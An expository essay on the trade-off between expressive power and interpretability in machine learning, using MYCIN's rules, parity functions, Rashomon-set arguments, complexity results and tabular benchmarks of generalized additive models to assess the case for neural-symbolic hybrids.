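# Expressive Power and Interpretability in Learning Systems, and Whether Neural-Symbolic Hybrids Reconcile Them

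## What are neural and symbolic systems, and why is one called powerful and the other readable?

Neural networks and symbolic systems are the two oldest traditions in artificial intelligence. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure fits to examples. A symbolic system is a program that reasons with explicit, named statements such as rules, logical formulas or code. Networks are called powerful because they can handle photographs, speech and other messy data. Symbolic systems are called readable because a person can follow their steps. A neural-symbolic system, or hybrid, combines a trained network with explicit symbolic reasoning, and each contributes to learning or to the output. Researchers build hybrids in the hope of getting both power and readability. Whether that hope is reasonable depends largely on what "power"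 and "readability" mean.

### A rule with two conditions

The classic symbolic system is MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* (1984) divides such a program into a knowledge base, which holds facts and rules, and an inference engine, which applies them. Given the fact A and the rules "if A, then B" and "if B, then C", the engine derives B and then C. MYCIN mostly runs such chains backwards. It starts from a question, such as which organism is causing the infection, looks up the rules that could answer it, and treats their conditions as new questions until it reaches something that only the doctor can supply.

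Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, reproduce one of these rules, Rule 009. If the gram stain of the organism is negative, and its shape is coccus, then there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is Neisseria. (The gram stain is a dye test that sorts bacteria into two groups, a coccus is a round bacterium, and Neisseria is a genus that includes one cause of meningitis.) The .8 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 for how much the conditions strengthen the conclusion. For supporting evidence $e$ and a hypothesis $h$ it is roughly

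$$\frac{P(h\mid e)-P(h)}{1-P(h)}$$

so evidence that raised the probability of Neisseria from 10% to 82% would earn a factor of 0.72/0.90 = 0.8. The formula is only a guide. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *Major Lessons from This Work*, concede that the experts' numbers also reflected how important it was to act on a conclusion.

When the laboratory correctly reports a gram-negative coccus, both conditions of Rule 009 hold, and the engine concludes Neisseria with a factor of .8. If someone ticks "gram-positive" by mistake, half of the evidence still points to Neisseria, but the rule's support falls to zero rather than .4 because every condition must hold. Shortliffe specifies in *Details of the Consultation System* that a rule whose premise is false "is simply ignored". MYCIN softens this a little by allowing conditions to hold to a degree, but the engine still abandons a rule when the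 evidence for a condition does not exceed 0.2, a cut-off that Buchanan and Shortliffe call arbitrary.

The failure is abrupt but easy to find. MYCIN logs every rule it tries, and the entry here would show that Rule 009 failed at clause 1. A doctor who read it would know to look at the stain again.

### A function fitted to past patients

The alternative is to collect records of patients whose organism the laboratory later identified, and fit a function to them. The smallest version is a single unit:

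$$p=\sigma(b+w_1x_1+w_2x_2),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x_1$ is 1 if the stain is negative and 0 otherwise, $x_2$ is 1 if the organism is round and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is the estimated probability of Neisseria. Training starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them by gradient descent, which compares $p$ with the true answer $y$ (1 or 0) for each patient and moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. With the usual measure of error, the update is $w_i \leftarrow w_i+\eta\,(y-p)\,x_i$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. If $\eta$ is 0.1 and $p$ was 0.31 for a patient who had Neisseria, the weight on each input equal to 1 rises by about 0.07.

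Suppose training ends at $b=-3$ and $w_1=w_2=2.2$ (numbers invented for illustration). A correctly recorded case then gives $p=0.80$, and the same case with the stain misrecorded gives 0.31. This change is more gradual than the rule's, but a doctor who acts on anything above one half would make the same mistake either way. Most of the robustness of fitted models comes from additional inputs. If the records also show a typical rash and crowded living conditions, and these together add 1.5 to the sum, the correctly recorded case gives 0.95 and the misrecorded case 0.67. The error still lowers the probability, but not below one half. If stains are often misrecorded in the training data too, gradient descent will settle on a smaller weight for them, without anyone having to estimate the error rate.

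Anyone can read the four weights in this small model. A neural network proper is opaque because it adds intermediate layers. With one such layer, it computes $h=\sigma(Wx+c)$, a list of intermediate quantities, and then $p=\sigma(b+v\cdot h)$. Each entry of $h$ mixes all the inputs, and training selects the mixtures for their effect on the error, whether or not they correspond to anything a doctor would recognise. A network with four inputs and three intermediate units needs 19 numbers, and large networks have billions or more. An engineer can print every number and every multiplication and still find no line that means "because it was gram-negative and round", and no failed clause that explains why $p$ dropped from 0.95 to 0.67.

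It would be unfair, however, to judge rule-based programs by a single rule. Buchanan and Shortliffe report that their best remedy for bad data was redundancy, with several overlapping rules that reach the same conclusion from different evidence. With such rules, MYCIN did at least as well as specialists in a blinded test published in 1979. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues had eight outside experts rate treatments for ten difficult meningitis cases. The experts found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty. In one case a purple rash was an important clue, but the program would have recommended treatment for the right disease without it, based on the patient's age and spinal fluid. Ten cases is a small sample, but it shows that a rule base can still work when one fact is missing.

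The arithmetic of certainty factors assumes that pieces of evidence are independent, so redundant rules count the same evidence twice unless the people writing them notice the overlap and adjust the numbers by hand. Gradient descent makes that adjustment automatically because it fits all the weights jointly. MYCIN therefore differs in robustness from a fitted model largely because it relied on people to correct for the overlap.

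### Three uses of each word

Expressive power, in the strict sense, is the range of input-output functions that a class of models can represent with a given amount of resources. People also use the phrase for the functions that training can find from a realistic amount of data, and for the accuracy of a trained model. These three things can differ, because a class may contain an excellent function that no known training procedure finds, and a model from a class with little expressive power may still be accurate on an easy task.

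Networks have no obvious advantage in power in the strict sense. Shortliffe points out that one or more MYCIN rules can represent any Boolean expression, that is, any combination of yes-no conditions. More generally, *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2017) surveys results according to which neural and symbolic systems can in practice compute the same things, give or take a polynomial overhead. Almost all of these results show only that an equivalent system exists, not how to construct it. One comparison even favours symbolic systems, since d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, judged that the networks of the time could represent only fragments of first-order logic, the language of statements about all or some objects. So when people call networks powerful, they usually mean that networks learn well in training and score well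 on particular tasks.

Buchanan and Shortliffe describe "a trade-off between simplicity and expressive power" even among symbolic representations. MYCIN's plain rules were easy to explain and edit, but they could not distinguish a cause from a definition or a chance association. Richer formats could make these distinctions but were harder to explain and debug.

Michel–Delétie and Sarker (2024) observe in *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI* that there is little consensus on what interpretability means. A workable definition is the degree to which a person can follow how a system reaches its outputs and predict what it will do. This includes following a single decision, understanding the model as a whole, and being able to check it. MYCIN does better on some of these than on others.

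MYCIN was very good at explaining single decisions. In a dialogue published by Scott and colleagues, the program asks whether an infection began in hospital, and the user types WHY. MYCIN replies with the rule under consideration, listing the conditions already established separately from the one still open. The user can then type HOW to learn where an established fact came from. In one instance, the program answers "You said so" and gives the number of the question the user had answered.

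The rules were harder to understand as a whole. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) note that a user who wanted the overall reasoning had to request a display of all the rules involved, and that the rules often left out the causal mechanisms behind them. One rule recommended pairing two drugs without mentioning that they reinforce each other. Contrary to the MYCIN team's assumption, a knowledge base good enough to solve cases was not good enough to teach from. The team declined to publish the rules for medical students because the rules were "not readable as text".

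Buchanan and Shortliffe say that no one could prove MYCIN's conclusions correct. Logical analysis of the rules exposed gaps, but they found that the best way to test a knowledge base was to run it on cases, which is also how engineers test a neural network. Some errors were basic. When the computer scientist John McCarthy told the program that a culture came from the amniotic fluid of a male patient, the program accepted it.

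MYCIN's explanations came from the log of the rules that the engine had applied. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026), in *Symbols and Neurons*, distinguish this interpretability by design from post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains an otherwise opaque model. One such method fits a simple rule to a network's outputs on patients similar to the one in question. The rule might be "gram-negative and round" when the network had relied on the rash, because the three features occurred together in those patients. An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation that the system performed, and Michel–Delétie and Sarker warn that post-hoc explanations may not be faithful. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues against using such explanations for that reason, and others who would accept them as long as users know their limits.

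### The cost of writing knowledge down

Writing the rules meant acquiring experts' knowledge. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, listed this task among the main technical problems of what he called knowledge engineering, and by 1984 Buchanan and Shortliffe called the task "the critical bottleneck". MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978, to cover a narrow area of medicine. Specialists stated what they knew, engineers translated it into rules, and both revised the result against test cases. Attempts to do without the engineers largely failed. When experts used different concepts, the team had no tool for reconciling them, and the best solution it found was to put one person, a "czar", in charge of consistency. *Learning Linear Causal Models* points out that some domains have no human expert to interview.

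Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984, was the most determined attempt to write down common sense, the knowledge that textbooks leave out because every reader has it. Lenat (1995) gives examples such as "You have to be awake to eat", and mentions a million more. Three decades after the project began, the company behind Cyc still interviewed subject-matter experts for each new application, according to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016). *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) puts the total at about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, and concludes that the project failed. That is around $7 an assertion, which is not exorbitant, and the difficulty seems to have been that nobody could say how many assertions would be enough.

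Learned models do not need the interviews. From about 2012, networks trained on large collections of data with fast graphics processors overtook earlier methods in image recognition, speech and translation, but their knowledge was stored in learned weights that no one could read. This renewed interest in combining neural networks with logic. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had described networks of neurons in logical terms in 1943, and a small research community had worked on joining the two traditions for decades. Besold and colleagues describe the community's aim as using the network for parallel computation and robust learning, and logic for explanation. In the cycle they describe, engineers translate known rules into a network, train it on examples, run it, and extract rules from it again. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb present such systems as a "third wave" of AI, after hand-built knowledge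 and deep learning (the training of networks with many layers).

### The argument for a combination

The case for hybrids, in its usual form, has five steps:

1. Neural networks learn robustly from noisy data.
2. Neural networks are opaque.
3. Explicit rules are transparent.
4. Explicit rules are brittle, and costly to write.
5. Therefore a system that combines networks with rules should have the virtues of both.

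Steps 1 and 4 are empirical, and both need qualifying. Networks tolerate the kind of noise that was present in their training data, but d'Avila Garcez and Lamb report the criticism that small deliberate changes to an input can overturn a deep network's output, and that performance tends to suffer on data unlike the training set. MYCIN and Cyc are good evidence that hand-written rules take a lot of work to write, but d'Avila Garcez and Lamb object to equating symbolic AI with such rules, since symbolic programs can learn too. *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez, 2025) adds that logic need not be limited to true or false, because there are well-developed logics for degrees of truth. Step 4 is therefore safest as a claim about rules that people write by hand and that either apply or do not.

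Steps 2 and 3 are partly matters of definition and partly claims about people. Once we decide whether "transparent" refers to one decision, the whole model or the possibility of checking, we still need to find out whether readers can actually do what that definition requires. The evidence on this is thin. Stan and colleagues reviewed 273 studies of symbolic explanation in deep learning, published between 2017 and mid-2025, and found that experiments with human subjects were scarce.

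Step 5 does not follow from the other four. It also requires that combining the parts preserves their strengths and removes their weaknesses. A hybrid might use a network to decide from the microscope image whether the organism is gram-negative and whether it is round, then pass the two answers to Rule 009. If all goes well, the network copes with smudged slides and the rule supplies a reason. But the network's reading of the slide is as opaque as before, one wrong reading stops the rule from applying just as the clerk's tick did, and somebody still had to write the rule. Whether a given hybrid combines the strengths of its parts or their weaknesses is an empirical question about that system.

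The argument for hybrids also depends on there being a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Stan and colleagues note that some researchers, including Rudin, consider this trade-off a myth. If those researchers are right, a readable model learned directly from data could also be accurate, and hybrids would need a different justification.

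## Does theory require a trade-off between expressive power and interpretability?

Grote and Buchholz write in *Shaking up the dogma* that they are "not aware of any actual proof" that accuracy and interpretability trade off against each other, though researchers often assume it. They contrast this with algorithmic fairness, where an impossibility theorem shows that two common statistical measures of fairness conflict. A comparable theorem about interpretability would need an agreed definition of the term, and none exists. Theorists have proved narrower results about measurable proxies for interpretability, such as the size of a model or the time it takes to compute an explanation.

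### The cost of a restriction

One result holds under almost any definition. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-no questions that ends in answers, which computer scientists call leaves. Let $\mathcal H$ be the class of all decision trees, and $\mathcal H_I$ the trees that some audience judges readable, perhaps those with at most eight leaves. If $R(h)$ is the error rate of a model $h$ on new cases, then

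$$\min_{h\in\mathcal H}R(h)\;\le\;\min_{h\in\mathcal H_I}R(h)$$

because the best readable tree also belongs to $\mathcal H$. The same holds for any class of models and any readable part of it. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, build on this inequality. They leave interpretability undefined and assume only that someone can sort the models into readable and unreadable ones without looking at the training data.

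The inequality leaves the size of the loss open, and the loss may be zero. It also compares the best model in each class, whereas training works from limited data and usually misses the best model. The error of a trained model $\hat h$ therefore has two parts:

$$R(\hat h)=\underbrace{\min_{h\in\mathcal H}R(h)}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{R(\hat h)-\min_{h\in\mathcal H}R(h)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

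Restricting a learner to readable models can never reduce the approximation error, but it can reduce the estimation error, because a smaller class offers fewer ways to fit chance patterns in a particular sample. In an invented example, the best network for some diagnosis errs on 10% of patients and the best small tree on 12%. With 1,000 training cases, the trained network's error might be 6 points above its best and the tree's 1 point above, so the tree has the lower error, 13% against 16%. Standard bounds on the estimation error shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cases, so with 100,000 cases the gaps might be 0.6 and 0.1 points. The network then has the lower error, 10.6% against 12.1%.

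Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relation between accuracy and interpretability can arise, which would explain why some researchers report a trade-off and others report that readable models do better. But their bounds are for the worst case, and they note that a particular trained model may do much better on new data than the bound for its class guarantees. Large neural networks often do, so a readable model is not automatically the better choice when data is scarce.

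### The parity of ten bits

The approximation error can be as bad as guessing. The parity function takes a string of $n$ bits (zeros and ones) and returns 1 if the number of ones is odd. If a decision tree tests one bit at a time and some path ends before testing every bit, flipping an untested bit changes the correct answer but not the tree's answer, so the tree must be wrong on one of the two inputs. A correct tree therefore tests all $n$ bits on every path and has $2^n$ leaves, or 1,024 for ten bits. If every path tests at most nine of the ten bits, the tree is right on exactly half of all inputs.

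A neural network needs only about $n$ threshold units in its intermediate layer. (A threshold unit outputs 1 if its weighted sum reaches a certain level, and 0 otherwise.) Let unit $k$ output 1 if at least $k$ of the bits are ones, and let the network compute

$$h_1-h_2+h_3-h_4+\dots\pm h_n$$

With seven ones, the first seven units output 1 and the sum is 1. With six ones, the sum is 0. For ten bits this network has 121 weights and thresholds. An English description is shorter than either, since it takes one sentence: the output is 1 if the number of ones is odd.

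The tree is large because trees of this kind offer no way to count, not because parity is hard to understand. If branches can rejoin, the tree becomes a decision diagram, which only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even and therefore needs 19 questions instead of 1,023. Any claim that readable models cannot represent some function thus depends on the language the models may use.

Even in a sufficiently rich language, most functions have no short description. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) measures the simplicity of a function by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that computes it. Parity is very simple by this measure. But there are $2^{1024}$ functions from ten bits to one, and fewer than $2^{1001}$ programs of at most 1,000 bits, so fewer than one function in eight million has a program that short. For nearly all these functions,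 a table of the 1,024 answers is about as short as any description. This counting argument is perhaps the nearest thing to a general trade-off theorem. However, it applies to functions picked at random, and there is little reason to think the functions people want to learn are like that.

For trees, there is a sharper result. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, fix a target, such as the classification that a trained network computes, and a suitably limited set of simple questions. They then consider how deep a tree of such questions must be to approximate the target, and prove that exactly one of the following holds:

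- Trees cannot approximate the target to every accuracy.
- Trees can reach any accuracy, but the accuracy alone puts no limit on the depth they need.
- One fixed depth is enough for every accuracy and every distribution of inputs.

Suppose a decision tree has to approximate the inside of a circle. If it can ask only about a point's height, it cannot separate points at the same height, so some error always remains. If it can ask which side of a straight line a point lies on, it can separate them, but it should have to grow without limit as the data crowd around the circle. If no data fall within a narrow band just outside the circle, the edges of a polygon fit inside the band and a fixed depth is enough. Bressan and colleagues show that intermediate cases, such as a depth that must grow slowly with the accuracy, do not occur. However, a tree of fixed depth can still be too large to read. The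 tree for ten-bit parity has a fixed depth of ten, but it has 1,024 leaves.

### Expressiveness against tractability in logic

If readability depends on the language, a richer language could improve it. However, Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman argued in *Expressiveness and Tractability in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (1987) that the more a language can express, the harder it becomes, in the worst case, to work out what follows from statements in it. At one extreme is a database of plain facts, where the program looks up the answer. At the other is full first-order logic, which can express that some patient on the ward has meningitis without specifying which. No procedure can decide for every statement of first-order logic whether it follows from the others.

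One small addition to a language can make reasoning in it much harder. Levesque and Brachman considered a language for describing categories, in which one can write "a person who has a child" or "a person all of whose children are doctors". A program must decide whether everything that fits one description must also fit another. It can do this by comparing the descriptions part by part, in time that grows roughly with the square of their length. If the language can also narrow a relation, so that one can write "children who have a friend" instead of "children", the task becomes at least as hard as checking that a formula of propositional logic is true under every assignment of truth values, for which nobody knows an efficient method.

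For example, suppose that all of a person's children who have a friend are doctors, and that all of the children who have only lawyers as friends are doctors too. Then all of the person's children are doctors, because each child either has a friend or has none, and a child with no friends trivially has only lawyers as friends. A part-by-part comparison misses this conclusion. To reach it, the program has to reason by cases, and the number of combinations of cases can double with each further condition.

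Symbolic systems thus face a trade-off of their own, between what the rules can state and how reliably a program can work out what follows from them. MYCIN's plain rules can express relatively little, but their consequences are relatively easy to compute. Hybrids that attach probabilities to their rules face a similar computational difficulty. The trade-off also affects human readers, because a richer language makes the rules shorter but doesn't reduce the work of combining them.

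### How hard it is to answer questions about a model

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) apply a similar measure to learned models. They treat one class of models as more interpretable than another if answering a given question about individual decisions takes less computation in the worst case.

One such question is how few inputs would have to change to reverse a decision. In the small model of Neisseria, the stain and the shape each have a weight of 2.2, and the other inputs are a rash and crowded living conditions. For a patient with all four findings, the weighted sum is 2.9, and anything above zero counts as a yes. Because the model is linear, a program can rank the findings by weight and remove them one at a time, starting with the largest. Without the stain the sum is 0.7, and without the stain and the shape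 it is −1.5, so the answer is two. This shortcut fails in a multilayer network, where the effect of one input can depend on all the others. A program may then have to search through combinations of inputs, and there are about 75 million ways to choose five inputs from 100.

The table gives the results of Barceló and colleagues for models with yes-no inputs. Its decision diagrams, which include ordinary decision trees, never test the same input twice on any path. "Polynomial time" means that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, which computer scientists usually regard as feasible. The other labels mark problems that have no polynomial-time method if standard conjectures, such as P ≠ NP, are true. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would remain hard even for a computer that could solve NP-complete problems instantly, and #P-complete problems involve counting solutions, which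 experts believe is harder still.

| Question about a decision | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most *k* inputs reverse it? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do these particular inputs settle it, whatever the rest are? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a set of at most *k* inputs that settles it? | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
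| With some inputs fixed, how many ways to fill in the rest give "yes"? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Questions about multilayer networks are never easier to answer than the same questions about the other models, which agrees with the usual view. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) finds the same pattern for the question of how much an input could change without affecting the output. Neither decision diagrams nor linear models are easier for every question. Finding a smallest sufficient set of inputs is easy for a linear model and NP-complete even for an ordinary decision tree. Counting is easy for a diagram but as hard for a linear model as for a network, although a program can efficiently approximate the count for linear models. Barceló and colleagues also show that questions about the smallest change are harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with 6, assuming a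 further conjecture and a limit on the precision of the weights.

This measure is only loosely related to human understanding, and Barceló and colleagues do not claim otherwise. It measures work relative to the size of the model, so the parity tree with 1,024 leaves does well on three of the four questions even though it is too large to read comfortably. The questions also cover every combination of inputs, including impossible ones like the male patient with amniotic fluid whom McCarthy presented to MYCIN. *Hard to Explain* (2024) studies the same kinds of model but restricts explanations to inputs that could plausibly occur.

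### The argument from many good models

These results concern what could happen with some function or model, and they don't establish whether real data require uninterpretable models. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), the trade-off arises when no accurate model is interpretable. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) argue in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* that for many datasets, an accurate and interpretable model probably does exist.

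The name comes from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four characters describe the same crimes in different ways. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed it for the observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. For a class of models $\mathcal F$, the Rashomon set is

$$\hat R_{set}(\mathcal F,\theta)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\hat L(f)\le \hat L(\hat f)+\theta\}$$

where $\hat L$ is the average loss on the training data (for instance the error rate), $\hat f$ is the model that minimises it, and $\theta$ is a tolerance, such as one percentage point. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to this set.

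The argument is simplest if simple models are assumed to be scattered at random through a more complex class. If 1% of the 100,000 models in the complex class are good, the chance that 526 models picked at random include no good one is about 0.5%. Semenova and colleagues calculate that a simple class of 526 models is enough to guarantee, with 99% probability, that its best model performs close to the best complex one, up to sampling error. If only 0.1% of the models are good, the simple class needs 5,156 models.

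Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that real simple classes are not random samples, so they also prove a version with more realistic assumptions. Every good complex model must have a simple model within some small distance $\delta$. The loss must also be smooth, so that moving a distance $\delta$ changes it by at most $K\delta$ for some constant $K$. A simple model is then in the Rashomon set if it is close to a model well inside the set, and a larger set can contain more of these simple models. The conclusion does not follow if the simple models are all concentrated in one part of the class, or if the loss changes abruptly between neighbouring models.

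Parity is an example of failure. Its Rashomon set, the functions that agree with it on at least 99% of inputs, contains fewer than one in $10^{280}$ of all functions of ten bits. None of them is in the simple class, which consists of trees with nine or fewer questions per path.

It is hard to tell in advance whether the assumptions hold, because the strongest guarantees involve performance on unseen data and the covering assumption is hard to check for most kinds of model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats the earlier work's rule of thumb that, if several very different kinds of model score about the same after training, the Rashomon set is probably large and it is worth searching for a simple model.

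### The role of noise

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributes large Rashomon sets to randomness in the outcomes. For example, whether someone will commit a crime within two years of leaving prison depends partly on events that no record contains. The explanation has four steps.

1. Noise increases the variance of the loss. If a model errs on 10% of cases and chance flips one label in five, its measured error rises to 26%, and the variance from 0.09 to 0.19.
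2. Higher variance widens the gap that one should expect between performance on training data and on new data.
3. An analyst who tests models on held-out data notices the gap and switches to a simpler class. In experiments on four real datasets, the best depth for a decision tree fell as the researchers added noise.
4. In a simpler class, a larger share of the models is good. The paper proves this for decision trees under certain assumptions, and measurements on 19 datasets agree.

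*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that this applies even if a complex process generated the data, because the analyst must still avoid fitting the noise. Semenova and colleagues concede that the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets comes mostly from experiments rather than tight theoretical bounds.

The argument from noise has two limits. First, noise matters here because it increases the estimation error, which shrinks as data accumulate, so a complex class may regain its advantage on a large enough dataset. Second, noise does not make a simple class any better at approximating the truth. If noise flips a random quarter of the labels in the parity problem, the correct function errs on 25% of cases, but every tree that does not read all the bits still errs on half. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, states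 both conditions, that there is enough noise and that the simpler functions can represent the complex ones well enough.

Rudin's paper replies to Breiman, who wrote in 2001 that accuracy generally requires more complex models. She thinks he concluded this because his idea of simplicity was narrow, limited to linear models and to trees that the algorithms of the time grew one split at a time. In a linear model, the predicted risk of reoffending must rise or fall with age at a constant rate. A generalized additive model uses a separate curve for each input, so the risk can fall and then level off, and the model still fits on a sheet of paper. As with parity, a more useful vocabulary takes the place of a larger model.

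But Rudin limits the argument to noisy problems. Whether a photograph contains a chair is not a matter of chance, and complex networks dominate in computer vision and language. If that is right, the argument weakens the case for hybrids that work from tables of patient records or loan applications, but does little to weaken it for hybrids that use a network to interpret images.

### Putting a price on readability

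Even without settling whether theory requires a trade-off, an analyst can measure how much accuracy is lost to interpretability on a particular dataset. *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) does this by finding the most accurate model at each level of interpretability. Because people take in a model piece by piece, the paper judges a model's interpretability by the sequence of simpler models that leads up to it, and penalises sequences that are long or pass through bad models.

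Their example is a formula that estimates a child's age from height and weight. With both inputs on a standard scale, the best linear formula is 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight, with a mean squared error of 0.25. Explaining it one term at a time, starting with weight, means first presenting a formula in which heavier children are younger. That formula has an error of 4.74, worse than the 2.04 from using neither input. Starting with height gives an error of 1.13. If each step must instead be the best available at that point, the error drops to 0.42 after one step but only to 0.39 after two. By this definition of readability, a two-step explanation raises the final error by 0.14. If readability depends only on the number of terms, the original formula is as readable as any other with two terms, so requiring a readable two-term formula doesn't increase the error.

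How much accuracy a readable model gives up therefore depends on the definition of readability as well as on the data. Sometimes a more readable model is just as accurate. Bertsimas and colleagues show two trees that distinguish two species of iris, each with three splits and two errors, but only one of them separates the species well at the first split. This does not contradict the Rashomon argument, which Dziugaite and colleagues treat as the special case in which restricting the choice to readable models adds little approximation error compared with the estimation error it removes.

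Requiring a readable rule can also increase computing time, even when it doesn't reduce accuracy. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule with three alternatives, each a list of conditions that must all hold, such as "gram-negative and round, or rash and fever, or stiff neck and headache". Even if such a rule fits the data perfectly, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a good rule in this form, unless a widely held conjecture is false. An efficient algorithm does exist if the output can instead be a list of clauses that must all hold. The rule above is equivalent to eight such clauses, including "gram-negative or rash or stiff neck". With ten inputs, however, the algorithm chooses among 8,000 possible clauses, and the list it returns may be too long to read. The bound on the number of examples it needs also grows with the cube of the number of inputs, instead of in proportion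 to it.

Worst cases of this kind do not rule out good results in practice. Rudin reports that current algorithms find accurate, sparse trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets. But *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) finds that these optimised trees can take up to a hundred times as long to compute as ordinary ones. Thoma, Vassiliades and Michael (2026) report in *Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies* that a hybrid that learns its own rules also needs more computation and longer training than a plain network of similar accuracy.

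## How much performance do readable models give up in practice?

Introductions to explainable AI often include a chart in which models become less accurate as they become more readable, from deep networks at one end to decision trees at the other. The best-known version comes from DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, which used it to announce a programme on explainable AI in 2016. Rudin reprinted the chart in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) and called it fictional. It was not based on any dataset, and its axes had no units. She also objected to comparing recent deep learning with a decision-tree algorithm from 1984, which ignored later improvements in readable models.

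The chart is still in use. *Hybrid Neuro-Symbolic Models for Ethical AI in Risk-Sensitive Domains* (Kolli, 2025) draws the same line through symbolic, hybrid and neural models, with the hybrids in the middle, using data that the caption describes as synthetic. Synthetic data can illustrate a trade-off between readability and performance, but it isn't evidence that the trade-off exists, and here that trade-off is the main argument for building hybrids.

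The tradeoff between performance and interpretability is difficult to measure because only performance has an accepted unit. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* counts the coefficients of linear models and the nodes of trees, but does not compare interpretability between different kinds of model. Most studies classify each type of model as readable or opaque and compare the accuracy of the two groups. The results differ considerably between tables, text and images.

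### How a generalized additive model works

For tables, such as patient records with one row per patient, the main readable competitor is the generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up its separate curves for the inputs:

$$p=\sigma\bigl(b+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_n(x_n)\bigr)$$

This is the single unit from the Neisseria example, with a curve $f_i(x_i)$ in place of each product $w_ix_i$. Suppose a model of reoffending has $b=-1$. Its curve for age gives 1.2 for a 19-year-old and −0.6 for a 45-year-old, and its curve for earlier convictions gives 0.6 for three (all numbers invented). With three convictions each, the 19-year-old gets a sum of 0.8, or a probability of 69%, and the 45-year-old gets a sum of −1, or 27%. A reader can see that the whole difference comes from age.

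The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used GAM, builds its curves from very small decision trees. Each tree uses one input to correct a little of the remaining error, the next tree does the same with the next input, and the procedure cycles through the inputs many times. The trees for any one input, such as age, add up to a single curve that an analyst can plot. Gradient-boosted trees, an opaque method, also add up many small trees, but each tree may use several inputs, so no set of simple plots can show the sum. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that gradient-boosted trees generally outperform deep networks on tabular data, so they are often the stronger baseline for judging a readable model.

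Adding separate curves has a cost when the effect of one input depends on another. Suppose a small dose of a drug is right for children and wrong for adults, and a large dose is the reverse. Write $s$ for the sum before $\sigma$. In an additive model,

$$s(\text{child, small})+s(\text{adult, large})=s(\text{child, large})+s(\text{adult, small})$$

because both sides contain the same terms. The two right combinations therefore cannot both have positive sums while the two wrong ones have negative sums. A pairwise term $f_{12}(\text{age},\text{dose})$, which an analyst can plot as a heat map, solves the problem, and EBMs can include a limited number of such terms. Even with every pairwise term, however, a GAM cannot compute the parity of three or more bits. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* accordingly expects GAMs to lose performance on datasets dominated by interactions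 among many inputs, while staying competitive on most tables, particularly small ones.

This makes the GAM useful for testing whether a more complex model is worth using. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes the GAM as a gradual transition between linear and complex models. An analyst can start with a linear model, allow curves, then allow pairwise terms, and check how much accuracy improves at each step.

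### Results on tables

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven GAMs with seven standard machine-learning models on 20 benchmark tables. They tuned every model extensively, over 68,500 runs in total, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability for tabular data.

This is good evidence that there is no strict trade-off, so a readable model need not be less accurate. Readable models may still be less accurate on some tables, though, and 20 tables are a small sample of the ones people use. One of the co-authors, Mathias Kraus, also led the development of IGANN, a GAM that did well in the comparison.

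*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* covers far more data, with 137 tables for regression (predicting a number) and 79 for binary classification (choosing between two classes). It measures how much performance depends on the choice of readable model, but it includes no opaque models, so it cannot directly measure the gap between the two kinds.

In regression, the choice of model mattered a lot. EBMs came first, closely followed by symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. Plain linear models were near the bottom, so comparing a neural network with linear regression overestimates how much performance readable models give up. In classification, EBMs had a slight advantage, and only naive Bayes (a simple probabilistic method) was clearly worse. The order of the others varied from table to table in ways the researchers could not predict.

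A comparison's settings can also make a readable model look worse than it is. IGANN outperformed EBMs in an earlier comparison by IGANN's developers, especially on small tables. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* finds that EBMs often do better, and attributes the earlier result to a setting that allowed EBMs no pairwise interaction terms.

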